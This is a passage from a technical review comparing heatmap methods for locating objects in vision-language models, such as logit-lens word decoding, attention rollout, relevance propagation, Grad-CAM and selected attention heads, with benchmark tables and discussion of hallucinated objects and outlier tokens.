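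| Class | Patches | Correct class in the top 3 | Correct class in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet | 1,131 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| Stop sign | 237 | 85.7% | 89.9% |
| Cat | 2,239 | 57.7% | 66.5% |
| Dining table | 7,403 | 25.4% | 74.9% |
| Cup | 181 | 9.4% | 30.4% |
| Person | 11,528 | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| All 78 classes tested | 55,988 | 32.7% | 52.2% |

The result for "person" is surprising, since people are among the easiest things for a VLM to describe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that patches showing people decode to more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl", while the everyday word for a banana or a toothbrush is also COCO's class name. Their captioning examples fit this explanation. In a photograph of men in uniform around a cake, "man" reached 96%, and in one of a woman cooking, "woman" reached 84%. They didn't test the explanation directly, for instance by adding up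 the probabilities of all words for people. Patches of people make up a fifth of the total, and excluding them would raise the top-3 accuracy over all classes from 33% to 41%.

Neo and colleagues found similar specificity in LLaVA-1.5. Patches on a child's face in a go-kart decoded to "look" and to "gaz", presumably the start of "gaze", where one might expect "face". Some patches decoded to words in other languages, such as the Chinese and Korean tokens for "year" and "month" on a photograph of a switch. A heatmap for the English word "month" would miss these patches. The result surprised Neo and colleagues because earlier research on related language models had found English words in the middle layers even when the text was in another language.

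One remedy is to score a group of words together. Veikherman and colleagues use the best-ranked of four spellings of each word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space, because the vocabulary treats these as separate tokens. A larger group could include "kitten" and the Chinese word for cat, with the probabilities added up. If a patch gives "cat" 0.30, "kitten" 0.25 and "Cat" 0.10, the sum is 0.65, so the probability is no longer split among the words. The group would have to exclude "fur" and "whiskers", which would also mark a dog. Adding words until the masks improve would make the method less zero-shot.

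### Enlarging and thresholding the grid

Jiang and colleagues describe the last two steps only briefly. They give the enlarged heatmap's size as 336 by 366 pixels, probably a misprint for 336 by 336, and don't name the interpolation method. They also don't say what threshold they used for segmentation or how they chose it. Trying several thresholds on the test masks and keeping the best would be a mild form of the implicit supervision that Choe and colleagues warn about.

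A threshold from one model is unlikely to suit another. Jiang and colleagues use the highest probability in the image to decide whether an object in a caption is a hallucination, and they set the threshold at 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.2 for InstructBLIP, 0.3 for Cambrian-1 and 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT (also known as LLaVA-1.6).

Heatmap values also vary from word to word, so a fixed threshold that outlines a toilet well could leave the mask for "person" empty. Setting the threshold at each heatmap's mean, as Chefer and colleagues do, adapts to both the model and the word, but it almost never returns an empty mask, which would be the correct result for "cat" in a picture without a cat.

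## Comparison with attention maps, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Word decoding's mIoU of 54% is hard to judge without the scores of other heatmaps on the same images. Several earlier methods also make heatmaps from a transformer, and most start from the attention weights. These heatmaps don't all measure the same thing, and some don't change with the word the user asks about.

### Raw attention and rollout

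Raw attention is the simplest. It takes the weights that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer L, usually averaged over the H heads:

raw(i) = (1/H) Σ_h α(i,L,h)

A raw attention map shows how much attention the last layer gave each patch, but not what the heads copied from it. In the earlier example, the cushion got twice as much attention as the face but added a tenth as much to the score for "cat", so the map would make the cushion look more important. CLIP also computes the attention weights without its text encoder, so the map for "cat" is the same as the one for "dog".

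Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing of patches in earlier layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results from the last layer back to the first:

rollout = (I + A_L) · (I + A_(L−1)) · … · (I + A_1)

The heatmap is the class token's row of this product. Suppose a model has two layers and two patches, a cat's face and a cushion. In the last layer, the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.5 to the face and 0.3 to the cushion. In the layer before, it gave 0.4 to itself and 0.3 to each patch, the face patch split its attention equally between itself and the cushion, and the cushion patch attended only to itself. The rollout scores are

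face: 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.11

cushion: 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.21

Raw attention ranks the face first, and rollout ranks the cushion first because half of the face patch's attention went there. Rollout would give this result even if the face patch had copied nothing useful from the cushion. Chefer and colleagues observed that rollout often highlights irrelevant patches and can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of heatmap methods, adds that rollout ignores the network's nonlinear steps.

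### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output. The user picks a class, gives its output a relevance of 1 and every other output 0, and passes the relevance backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to it, counting only positive contributions:

R_j = Σ_i [x_j⁺ w_ji⁺ / Σ_j′ x_j′⁺ w_j′i⁺] · R_i

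Here x_j is the value of input j, w_ji is the weight connecting it to unit i, and the plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the final heatmap divides the original relevance of 1 among the parts of the image.

Transformers break this scheme in several places. LRP's usual rule assumes that a network sets negative values to zero, which most transformers don't do. Residual connections can also produce very large relevance scores. If a layer adds 1,000 to a running value of −999, the result is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives 1,000 to the layer's output and −999 to the running value. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the image, and the rule passes the full relevance to each, which doubles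 the total.

Chefer and colleagues added a rescaling step that restores the total and limits how much relevance either part can receive. They then combined the relevance R of each attention weight with its gradient ∇A, which is how much the score for the chosen class would change if that weight changed slightly:

Ā_l = I + average over heads of (∇A_l ⊙ R_l)⁺

C = Ā_L · Ā_(L−1) · … · Ā_1

Here ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and the heatmap is again the class token's row. The method resembles rollout, except that each attention weight counts only to the extent that it raised the chosen score. A head that attends to a dog and lowers the score for "cat" therefore contributes nothing to the "cat" heatmap, but it can contribute to the "dog" heatmap.

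Most of the benefit comes from the last layer. With an ImageNet classifier, the method had an mIoU of 62.0% using all layers, 59.9% using only the last and 39.1% using only a layer near the input. Partial LRP, a simpler variant, also stops at the last layer's attention weights, but shows their relevance without the gradient.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM was developed for convolutional networks, where each layer produces a stack of maps called channels. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the chosen score over all positions in that channel, then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero.

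In a vision transformer, it isn't obvious what should serve as a channel. The final patch vectors don't work because the classifier reads only the class token, so their gradients are all zero. Chefer and colleagues use the class token's attention map in the last layer, with one channel per head:

gradcam(i) = (Σ_h g_h · α(i,L,h))⁺

where g_h is the average gradient for head h. Say that one head gives 0.30 of its attention to a cat patch and 0.05 to a dog patch, and a second head does the opposite. If g is 2 for the first head and −1 for the second when the class is "cat", the cat patch scores 0.55 and the dog patch scores zero. For "dog" the weights would swap, and so would the scores. Raw attention gives both patches 0.175 for either word.

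Grad-CAM is also closely related to the patch decomposition of CLIP. If one ignores the last MLP and treats the normalization as fixed, the gradient of CLIP's score for a text t with respect to the weight α(i,L,h) is

⟨P · W_VO(L,h) · z(i,L−1), t⟩

which is the match between the text and what the head copies from patch i. Multiplying it by the weight itself gives exactly that patch's direct contribution through the head. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the patches first, so it loses the differences between them. In the earlier example, the face had a weight of 0.05 and a match of 2.0, and the cushion had 0.10 and 0.1. Their contributions are 0.10 and 0.01. With the average match of 1.05 in place of their own, Grad-CAM gives the face 0.05 and the cushion 0.11. It depends on the word, but only by choosing among the attention maps of the last layer's heads.

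### Which heatmaps change with the word

| Heatmap | What it measures | Does it change with the word? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | The class token's weights in the last layer | No |
| Rollout | Attention paths through all layers | No |
| LRP and partial LRP | Shares of the chosen output, passed backwards | In principle, but hardly in practice |
| Gradient-weighted relevance (Chefer) | Attention that raised the chosen output, over all layers | Yes |
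| Grad-CAM | Last-layer attention, with heads weighted by their effect on the output | Yes |
| Patch decomposition of CLIP | What each patch added to the match with a text | Yes |
| Word decoding in a VLM | The probability of a word at each image token | Yes, but not with the question |
| Text-to-image attention in a VLM | The weights that a position in the text gives to the image tokens | Yes, with all the text up to that position |

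Chefer and colleagues tested LRP by masking pixels of ImageNet pictures, starting with those the heatmap scored highest, and measuring how fast a classifier's accuracy fell. They ran the test once with heatmaps for the class the model predicted and once with heatmaps for the correct class. A heatmap that depends on the class should do better with the correct class. The numbers below are areas under the accuracy curve in percent, and lower is better.

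| Method | Heatmap for the predicted class | Heatmap for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 33.56 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.03 | 16.04 |

Changing the class barely affects the two LRP variants. The differences for the other methods are small too, presumably because the predicted class is correct for most images. Rollout scored 20.05 and raw attention 23.99, both much better than Grad-CAM. A heatmap that depends on the class can therefore be worse at finding the pixels that matter than one that does not.

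Images in ImageNet-Segmentation have a single main object, so the benchmark can't show whether a heatmap ignores the word in this way. If a photograph has a cat covering 144 patches and a dog covering 96, a heatmap that perfectly outlines both animals whatever the word has an IoU of 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog". If the photograph showed only one of the animals, the same method would score 100%.

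Chefer and colleagues compare the methods directly on photographs that contain objects of two classes, but they show only example heatmaps for each class, without scores. Only Grad-CAM and their own method gave different heatmaps for the two classes, and they found Grad-CAM's unconvincing. The scores in earlier sections for scenes with many classes cover versions of the patch decomposition and modified versions of CLIP, but not Grad-CAM or relevance propagation.

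### The comparison on CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues compared all of these methods with their patch decomposition on ImageNet-Segmentation. The first three columns give their results for CLIP in percent (mAP is mean average precision). The last column gives the mIoU that Chefer and colleagues had measured on the same dataset with a ViT-Base model trained to classify ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP | mIoU on the ImageNet classifier |
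|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 | 40.82 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 | 61.95 |
| Patch decomposition | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 | n/a |

The decomposition scores highest on every measure. Its mIoU is 7 points higher than that of gradient-weighted relevance and 10 points higher than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM comes second on pixel accuracy but sixth of seven on mAP, possibly because it sets so many patches to zero. A heatmap that marks little gets few background pixels wrong, which helps pixel accuracy. But average precision depends on how patches are ranked, and the patches at zero are all tied.

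Raw attention, which uses no text, is only 0.7 points behind Grad-CAM on mIoU and well ahead of it on mAP. Making the map depend on the word evidently helps little on these images, so the decomposition's lead probably comes from better outlines.

The ranking also depends on the model. On the classifier, partial LRP and rollout beat raw attention by 9 to 12 points, but on CLIP they fall behind it. The highest mIoU in the table is 61.95%, for gradient-weighted relevance on the classifier, which was trained on ImageNet labels. One possible reason for rollout's drop on CLIP is that some background patches store information about the whole image, and rollout would add up the attention to these patches over all the layers.

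The set-up may also have given the decomposition an advantage. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes from their heatmap, and they describe this step only for their own method. Grad-CAM might also benefit from it, but raw attention can't, because it gives the same heatmap for every class and the subtraction would leave nothing. They report no error bars and don't name the CLIP model beside the table.

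### The comparison on LLaVA

Jiang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on the same dataset, with LLaVA-1.5 and the CLIP encoder inside it (ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels).

| Method | Model | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to image tokens | LLaVA | 67.28 | 39.27 | 73.96 |
| Raw attention | CLIP | 69.81 | 45.19 | 77.30 |
| Patch decomposition | CLIP | 75.57 | 53.60 | 80.22 |
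| Word decoding | LLaVA | 76.16 | 54.26 | 79.90 |

Word decoding reaches an mAP of 79.90, compared with 73.96 for the VLM's attention. The reported 8.03% improvement is relative, and the difference is 5.94 points. The gain in mIoU is larger, at 15 points.

Word decoding scores 0.59 points higher than the decomposition of CLIP on pixel accuracy and 0.66 higher on mIoU, but 0.32 lower on mAP, the only one of the three measures that doesn't depend on a threshold. This table has no error bars either. The two papers' mIoU scores for the patch decomposition, 54.50 in the first table and 53.60 in the second, give a rough idea of the noise. That 0.9-point difference may come from using another CLIP model, but it is larger than any gap between word decoding and the decomposition.

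The table therefore doesn't show that the language model adds any localization. LLaVA's language model takes CLIP's projected patch vectors as input, so a good heatmap in its later layers may only mean that it kept the spatial information already in those vectors. The result does show that this information survives the projection and the language model's layers in a form that can be decoded with the unembedding matrix. Testing whether the language model improves localization would require scoring the same image tokens before and after those layers. The logit lens can't score them before the layers, because they don't yet decode to sensible words.

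The VLM's attention performs worst, with an mIoU of 39.27%. If the score averages object and background, that is close to the 37.5% of the empty mask in the earlier example. Jiang and colleagues used the attention from the generated words to the image tokens but don't specify which layers and heads they took it from. Later research has shown that this choice makes a very large difference.

### Choosing a few attention heads

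In a VLM, a text token's attention over the image tokens depends on the words before it. This gives attention an advantage over word decoding for a phrase such as "the cat on the left". Image tokens that precede the phrase can't encode it, but the last token of the phrase can combine all its words and attend to the correct cat.

The average of these attention maps is a poor heatmap because it is sparse and noisy. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that a few individual heads give much better heatmaps. They searched for these heads in two steps, using 1,000 random image-phrase pairs from the RefCOCO training set.

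The first step keeps the heads that put enough attention weight on the image. For each head, it sums the last text token's attention weights over all image tokens and averages this sum over the 1,000 pairs. Most heads have a low average. The cut-off is the value where the sorted curve of averages bends most sharply, which is 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The second step looks for compact maps. Each remaining head's map is cut at its own mean, and the marked patches form connected groups. The spatial entropy is

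H = −Σ_n P_n log P_n

where P_n is the share of the marked patches in group n. If all 60 marked patches form one group, the entropy is 0. If 40 form a group and the other 20 are scattered singly, it is about 1.64. For every pair, Kang and colleagues note the ten heads with the lowest entropy, then rank the heads by how often they appear on these lists. Head 24 of layer 14 came first in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

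Neither step uses a box or a mask. A compact map in the wrong place would also have an entropy of 0, so Kang and colleagues checked the ranking against annotated masks. Heads that the procedure chose more often had higher IoUs, with rank correlations above 0.7 in all the models they tested.

To locate an object, they smooth the maps of the top three heads, add them up and threshold the sum. The table gives box accuracy in percent on the validation sets, presumably the share of phrases for which the predicted and annotated boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5, the usual measure for this task. GroundVLP is an earlier training-free method. Shikra and CogVLM are VLMs fine-tuned to give locations.

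| Method | Training on boxes for this task | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | No | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Three heads, LLaVA-7B | No | 80.3 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| Three heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B | No | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Three heads, LLaVA-1.5-13B | No | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Shikra-7B | Yes | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| CogVLM-17B | Yes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the three heads come within two points of Shikra, a fine-tuned model of the same size. The "no" in the second column needs qualifying because LLaVA-1.5's training included RefCOCO phrases with locations written as text. LLaVA-7B, presumably the original model without that data, scored about 5 to 6 points lower on each set, so the extra training may have helped but can't explain most of the result. If Kang and colleagues chose three heads by comparing scores on annotated images, that choice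 also used a little supervision.

Another approach trains an extra network to refine the attention of a frozen VLM. Kang and colleagues describe F-LMM as a method of this kind. It trains its mask-refinement modules on grounding datasets, so the quality of its masks depends partly on that supervision and can't be used to measure what the VLM's attention contains by itself.

### Choosing layers without masks

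Earlier attention-based methods often chose the layer that scored best on annotated validation images. *Segmentation From Attention*, an ICML 2026 paper, instead chooses the layer using InfoScore, an entropy measure that needs only unlabelled images and a list of classes. *The Power of One* (Hossain, Siam and colleagues, 2025), apparently an earlier version of the same work, gives the details.

Each layer's attention maps yield a probability for every class at every patch. Averaging over the patches gives one class distribution per image. InfoScore divides the entropy of the average distribution over all images by the average entropy of the single images:

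InfoScore(l) = H_dataset(l) / H_image(l)

A good layer should assign a high probability to one class for each image, and that class should vary across images. Suppose one photograph shows a cat and another shows a dog. A layer that assigns 90% probability to the right animal each time has an image entropy of 0.33 and a dataset entropy of 0.69, so it scores 2.1. A layer that assigns 90% to "cat" both times scores 1, as does a layer that always assigns 50% to each animal.

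InfoScore measures whether a layer picks out classes, and it contains no information about position. Shuffling all the patches within every image would leave it unchanged. It still works as a guide to segmentation, perhaps because a layer that attends to the right object also tends to identify the class. On PASCAL VOC with a background class, the two layers with the highest InfoScore in BLIP gave an mIoU of 58.0%. The average of all twelve layers gave 42.8%, the last two layers 19.6%, and a randomly chosen layer 21.5%. (BLIP is an older VLM in which a text encoder attends to the image's patches through separate cross-attention layers.)

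Hossain and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and a version of each model fine-tuned on one example image with a mask per class. Scores are mIoU in percent, using the two best layers for BLIP and the best layer for LLaVA.

| Model | Masks used | PASCAL VOC | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 58.0 | 42.6 |
| BLIP | One per class | 67.5 | 45.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 41.8 | 24.7 |
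| LLaVA-1.5-7B | One per class | 59.8 | 37.3 |

With related words added to the prompts, BLIP without masks reached 60.2% on VOC and 42.8% on COCO objects. The best of the training-free CLIP methods that Hossain and colleagues list reached 64.1% and 37.5%, so selected attention is competitive with repaired versions of CLIP. Their method uses two layers by default but one on ADE20K, where one did slightly better, so this involved a small amount of tuning on the test scores.

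These scores also depend on two steps applied to the attention maps. First, the method multiplies each class's map by the model's estimate that the class is in the picture, which for LLaVA is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked. Without this step, the score on VOC fell from 58.0% to 25.1% for BLIP and from 40.7% to 23.3% for LLaVA with two layers, because the attention also responds to classes that are absent. The method then smooths the maps to sharpen the outlines.

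LLaVA-1.5-7B does very well in the test by Kang and colleagues and much worse in this one, but the tasks differ greatly. In RefCOCO, the phrase describes an object in the picture and the answer is a box. On VOC, the method must choose among 21 classes at every patch and trace the outlines. Neither test includes word decoding, and the comparison by Jiang and colleagues doesn't include selected heads. Word decoding's 15-point mIoU advantage over LLaVA's attention would probably shrink if the attention came from the three best heads.

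## Absent objects, displaced information and other sources of error

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers made heatmaps for objects they knew were in the picture. Someone checking a VLM's description doesn't know in advance whether an object is there, and every word produces a heatmap on every picture because the softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero.

### Words for objects that are not in the picture

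To measure how strongly absent objects decode, Jiang and colleagues took 5,000 COCO photographs and recorded, for each of the 80 COCO categories, the highest probability that its name reached at any image token in any layer. In both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, categories in the photograph generally scored higher than a random sample of absent ones, but the absent ones still scored above zero. For LLaVA, each score is the highest of 18,432 probabilities, so a single accidental peak is enough to raise it.

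The most important case is an absent object that the model has mentioned. Jiang and colleagues also had VLMs caption COCO photographs and tested whether the same score could distinguish the real objects in the captions from the hallucinated ones. The table gives the ROC-AUC for this test. The baseline is the probability the model assigned to the word when it wrote the caption.

| Model | Photographs | Probability when writing the word | Highest probability over image tokens |
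|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 500 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 | 500 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Decoding the image tokens beats the baseline for every model. But for LLaVA-1.5, the model used in the segmentation test, a hallucinated object scores higher than a real one in almost a third of random pairs. Hallucinated objects are probably harder to detect than random absent ones, because models tend to hallucinate things that would fit the scene.

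Plotting can hide the remaining difference between present and absent objects. In one photograph, a man and a girl are riding a horse, and LLaVA's caption also mentions a dining table. The highest probability in any patch was 96.33% for "horse" and 2.43% for "dining table". If the "dining table" probabilities are rescaled to a maximum of 1, a cut-off of 0.5 marks every patch above about 1.2% as part of a table.

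The simplest check is to write the unscaled maximum next to each heatmap and compare it with the maxima for the same word on photographs that don't contain the object. The word has to be the same because some words, such as "person", score low even on the things they name. Feucht and colleagues ran this kind of test on sampled photographs with and without each COCO category. For the plain logit lens, the two groups began to separate only in the late layers, so the maximum from an early layer may not show that an object is absent.

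### What the model attends to when it names a missing object

Attention maps are even less useful for detecting that an object is absent. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and used the human annotations to sort the objects it mentioned into real and hallucinated. When the model writes an object's name, its attention to the image is strongest in layers 20 to 27, and in those layers real and hallucinated objects received about the same amount of attention. In both cases the attention also concentrated on particular regions, so an attention map for "bowl" can look well localized in a picture without a bowl.

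They then decoded the most attended image tokens with the logit lens. When LLaVA named a suitcase that was in the picture, these tokens decoded to "suit" or "lug", presumably the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it named a cell phone that wasn't there, it had attended to a blurry patch on the ground that did not decode to "cell phone".

To find out why the model attended to such places, Wang and colleagues covered the most attended patches and had it describe the picture again. In about two thirds of the hallucinations, the object disappeared from the new description. They attribute these cases to ambiguous regions, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model took for a bowl. In the other third, the object stayed and the attention moved elsewhere. They think these hallucinations come from what usually appears together, such as a microwave in a kitchen. The attended regions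 could decode correctly to things in the picture, but the model still wrote "microwave". Covering patches also changes the picture in other ways, so a test that covered the same number of random patches would make the two-to-one split more convincing.

Anyone with access to the model's attention weights can repeat the decoding step. Wang and colleagues used it to build a hallucination detector that decodes the three most attended image tokens and compares the results with the word the model wrote, counting words of similar meaning as matches. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that it flags, was 0.79. Jiang and colleagues' score, the highest probability anywhere in the image, reached 0.68. The gain may come partly from checking the most attended tokens and partly from accepting similar words.

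### Patches that store information about the whole image

A heatmap can also have a bright spot in an empty corner when the object is elsewhere in the picture, often because of the image encoder. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch vectors in large vision transformers are about ten times as long as the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, these outliers made up 2.37% of the patches and appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training. Only the three largest DINOv2 models had them.

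Outliers tend to form on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain wall. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to test what information they contain. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the grid 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% for outliers. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from an ordinary patch and 79.1% from an outlier. The researchers propose that the network learns which patches contain nothing new and reuses them to store information about the whole picture. They couldn't fully determine which training conditions cause this.

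Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in a CLIP model to fewer than ten neurons. By copying these neurons' highest activations to other positions and setting the rest to zero, they could move the outliers anywhere in the image and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. An outlier's location therefore need not be related to the location of the object whose information it holds.

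Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that outliers survive the projection into the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which matters for heatmaps from a VLM. Most patch vectors from the model's encoder had a length below 60, but typically three to five per image were above 100. To decode the vectors, Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the image tokens inside the language model, so that each token passed through alone. On 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the outliers were strongly associated with "cat" or "person", and ordinary patches much less so. Since the tokens couldn't exchange information in the language model, "cat" must already have been in the vector that the encoder supplied.

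Luo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the encoder's vectors. A classifier given the average of an image's outliers chose the right object out of ten 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the average of five random ordinary patches. When classifiers had to identify which quarter of the image the object was in, accuracy was 31.0% with the outliers and 29.5% with the ordinary patches, while guessing would give 25%. An outlier in the top right corner can therefore decode to "cat" while containing almost no information about where the cat is.

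Outlier patches do more damage when the object is small. If a cat covers 144 patches and a heatmap marks all of them plus four outliers, the IoU is 144/148, or 97%. If the object covers only four patches, the same four outliers reduce the IoU to 50%. Outliers can do more harm when the heatmap is divided by its maximum. Suppose an outlier in an empty corner gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the patches on the cat give 0.3. After the division, the cat's patches have a value of 0.33, and a cut-off at 0.5 keeps only the outlier. The pointing test would also count this as a miss.

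Not every long vector contains the name of an object. Luo and colleagues distinguish the encoder's outliers from tokens that attract a lot of attention but arise only inside the language model. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes the latter as carrying little meaning and lying mostly in the background. In one comparison, 90.5% of them were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens. The encoder's training also matters. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates outliers in models trained without text, such as DINOv2, more with texture and structure than with high-level concepts.

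A user can look for outliers by plotting the lengths of the encoder's patch vectors. In LLaVA, a gap in lengths between 60 and 100 makes them easy to see. The cut-off depends on the model. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, and Luo and colleagues used 35 for an InternVL model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2% of a model's vectors as outliers. This rule can be applied to any model, but with 576 patches per image it flags about 12 patches per image on average, even if the model has no real outliers.

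A more decisive check is to move the outliers out of the image patches. Darcet and colleagues trained new models with register tokens, and the outliers disappeared from the patches. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues get a similar effect without training by adding an empty token and redirecting the responsible neurons' activations to it. With this method, two CLIP models kept the same ImageNet accuracy, 71.3% and 76.4%, and segmentation from attention maps improved by about five points of mIoU. If a bright corner goes dark after this change, it was showing stored information and not an object.

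Outliers probably explain only part of some models' poor scores. Feucht and colleagues found a possible outlier in Qwen3-VL that decodes to "outdoors". They suggest, but didn't test, that such tokens may partly explain why their heatmaps match COCO's masks so badly. When Darcet and colleagues added registers to a CLIP-style model and trained a linear classifier to segment images from its patch vectors, the mIoU rose only from 26.6% to 26.7%.

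### Words that come from the surroundings

Ordinary patches can also decode to a word for something next to them. The encoder mixes information between patches. Inside the language model, each image token can then take in more, but only from the rows above it and from tokens to its left in the same row. A patch of sofa below a cat's head can therefore pick up "cat" from the head at this stage, but a patch above the head can't.

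*Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) separates a token's own content from what the language model adds by giving the model a single image token and an instruction to describe what it shows. If the most probable word has a probability near zero, the token has little recognizable content of its own. However, the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a sofa patch could still yield "cat". To rule out the cat's own patches as the source, a user could cover the cat in the photograph and run the whole model again. If the sofa patch still decodes to "cat", the word came from the rest of the scene, such as a food bowl or a scratching post.

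Some errors occur because the language model predicts the next word. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with a collection of text vectors instead of the vocabulary. In one example, it matches a token to "couch", while the logit lens gives "so" and "potato", presumably because "potato" often follows "couch". A heatmap for "potato" would be bright at that token even though the picture contains no potato.

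Printed words in an image can also cause errors. Feucht and colleagues found that a patch containing the printed text "PATHWAY" decodes to "pathway" under their corrected lens. A heatmap for "cat" may therefore mark a sign that says "cat", and readers can only notice this by looking at the image. Marking the sign is an error if the heatmap is meant to outline animals, but correct if it is meant to show what information each patch contains.

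### Heatmaps that ignore the question

Suppose a photograph shows two cups and a user wants "the cup on the left". In LLaVA and, as Veikherman and colleagues note, most current VLMs, the image tokens come before the question, and causal masking stops them from attending to it. The heatmap for "cup" is therefore identical whether the question is about the left cup, the right cup or something else.

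As in the earlier example of two cats, even a perfect heatmap marks both cups. If the cups are apart, a program can split the marked patches into connected groups and keep the leftmost group. This gives the correct mask, but the VLM has only located the cups, and the program has selected the left one. If the cups touch, they form a single group and the method fails.

Objects described by their relation to other objects are harder to locate. For "the cup on the book", one might multiply the heatmaps for "cup" and "book", but the two objects occupy different patches. A cup patch with 0.5 for "cup" and 0.01 for "book" would get 0.005, as would a book patch with the scores reversed. The product is low everywhere and doesn't show which cup is on the book. Phrases such as "the cup she is holding" also depend on a relation that a map of single words doesn't represent.

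Veikherman and colleagues avoid the problem by using human-drawn boxes. To test whether a model has encoded the colour of a particular car, they decode only the tokens inside that car's box. This is reasonable for studying what the tokens contain, but it means a person has already located the car, and a user with a new photograph has no such box.

The model itself can use the question at its text tokens, so the attention heads that Kang and colleagues selected can handle such phrases. Feucht and colleagues show the same effect with two attention heads in a small Qwen3-VL model. On the same picture, the heads attended to a subtitle when the prompt was to transcribe the text, to a mouse when the question was about the animal, and to a lifebuoy when it was about the lifebuoy's colour.

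To check whether a particular VLM has this limit, a user can run it on one photograph with two different questions and compare the stored image vectors. If they are identical apart from rounding, the heatmap can't depend on the question. Image tokens can attend to any text that comes before them, so a question placed before the image can affect the image vectors, though a model trained mostly with the image first may make little use of it.

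Some designs remove the limit. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) loosens the mask so that image tokens can also attend to later tokens, and reports better performance although the model was trained with the strict mask. *Q-Mask* (2026), a system for locating text in images, keeps the language model's order but adds a module after it, in which the image tokens attend to the question to produce a mask that depends on it. Q-Mask is trained with a segmentation loss, so its masks are not zero-shot.

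Letting the question reach the image tokens also creates a new source of error. If the question is "Where is the cat?", an image token can pick up "cat" from the question and decode to it even if the picture has no cat. To detect this, a user would need to compare the heatmap with one for a question that doesn't mention cats.

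## Readouts and training that sharpen heatmaps in newer models

The good masks from word decoding came from LLaVA-1.5, which combines a frozen CLIP encoder with a language model. The plain logit lens does worse on newer VLMs. Feucht and colleagues tested it on COCO photographs with two Qwen3-VL models, whose developers trained the image encoder together with the language model. Qwen3-VL-8B had an mIoU of 0.161 and a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.374, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B had 0.223 and 0.462. Some researchers have tried to sharpen the heatmaps by changing only the readout. Others train the model so that its image tokens decode to the right words.

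### What the low scores mean

Feucht and colleagues made one heatmap for each category in each photograph, for a total of 1,216 heatmaps from 512 photographs. They compared each heatmap with a mask of all the objects in that category. They counted an image token as part of the object if the mask covered more than 10% of its pixels, and 15.7% of the tokens met this threshold.

A heatmap that marked every token would therefore have an IoU of about 0.157, so the 8B model's 0.161 is barely better than marking the whole picture. (These scores must count only the object's IoU, because an empty mask would get 0.42 if they averaged in the background. This makes them hard to compare with LLaVA's 54.3% on ImageNet-Segmentation, which probably does include the background.)

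Random scores would have an average precision of about 0.157, and the lens scored more than twice that on both models. The weak point is probably the use of one cut-off for all photographs, a probability of 0.0003 for the 8B model. When the useful probabilities are this small, a slight difference between two photographs can decide whether a mask covers the cat, the whole room or nothing.

### Comparing patches with words in context

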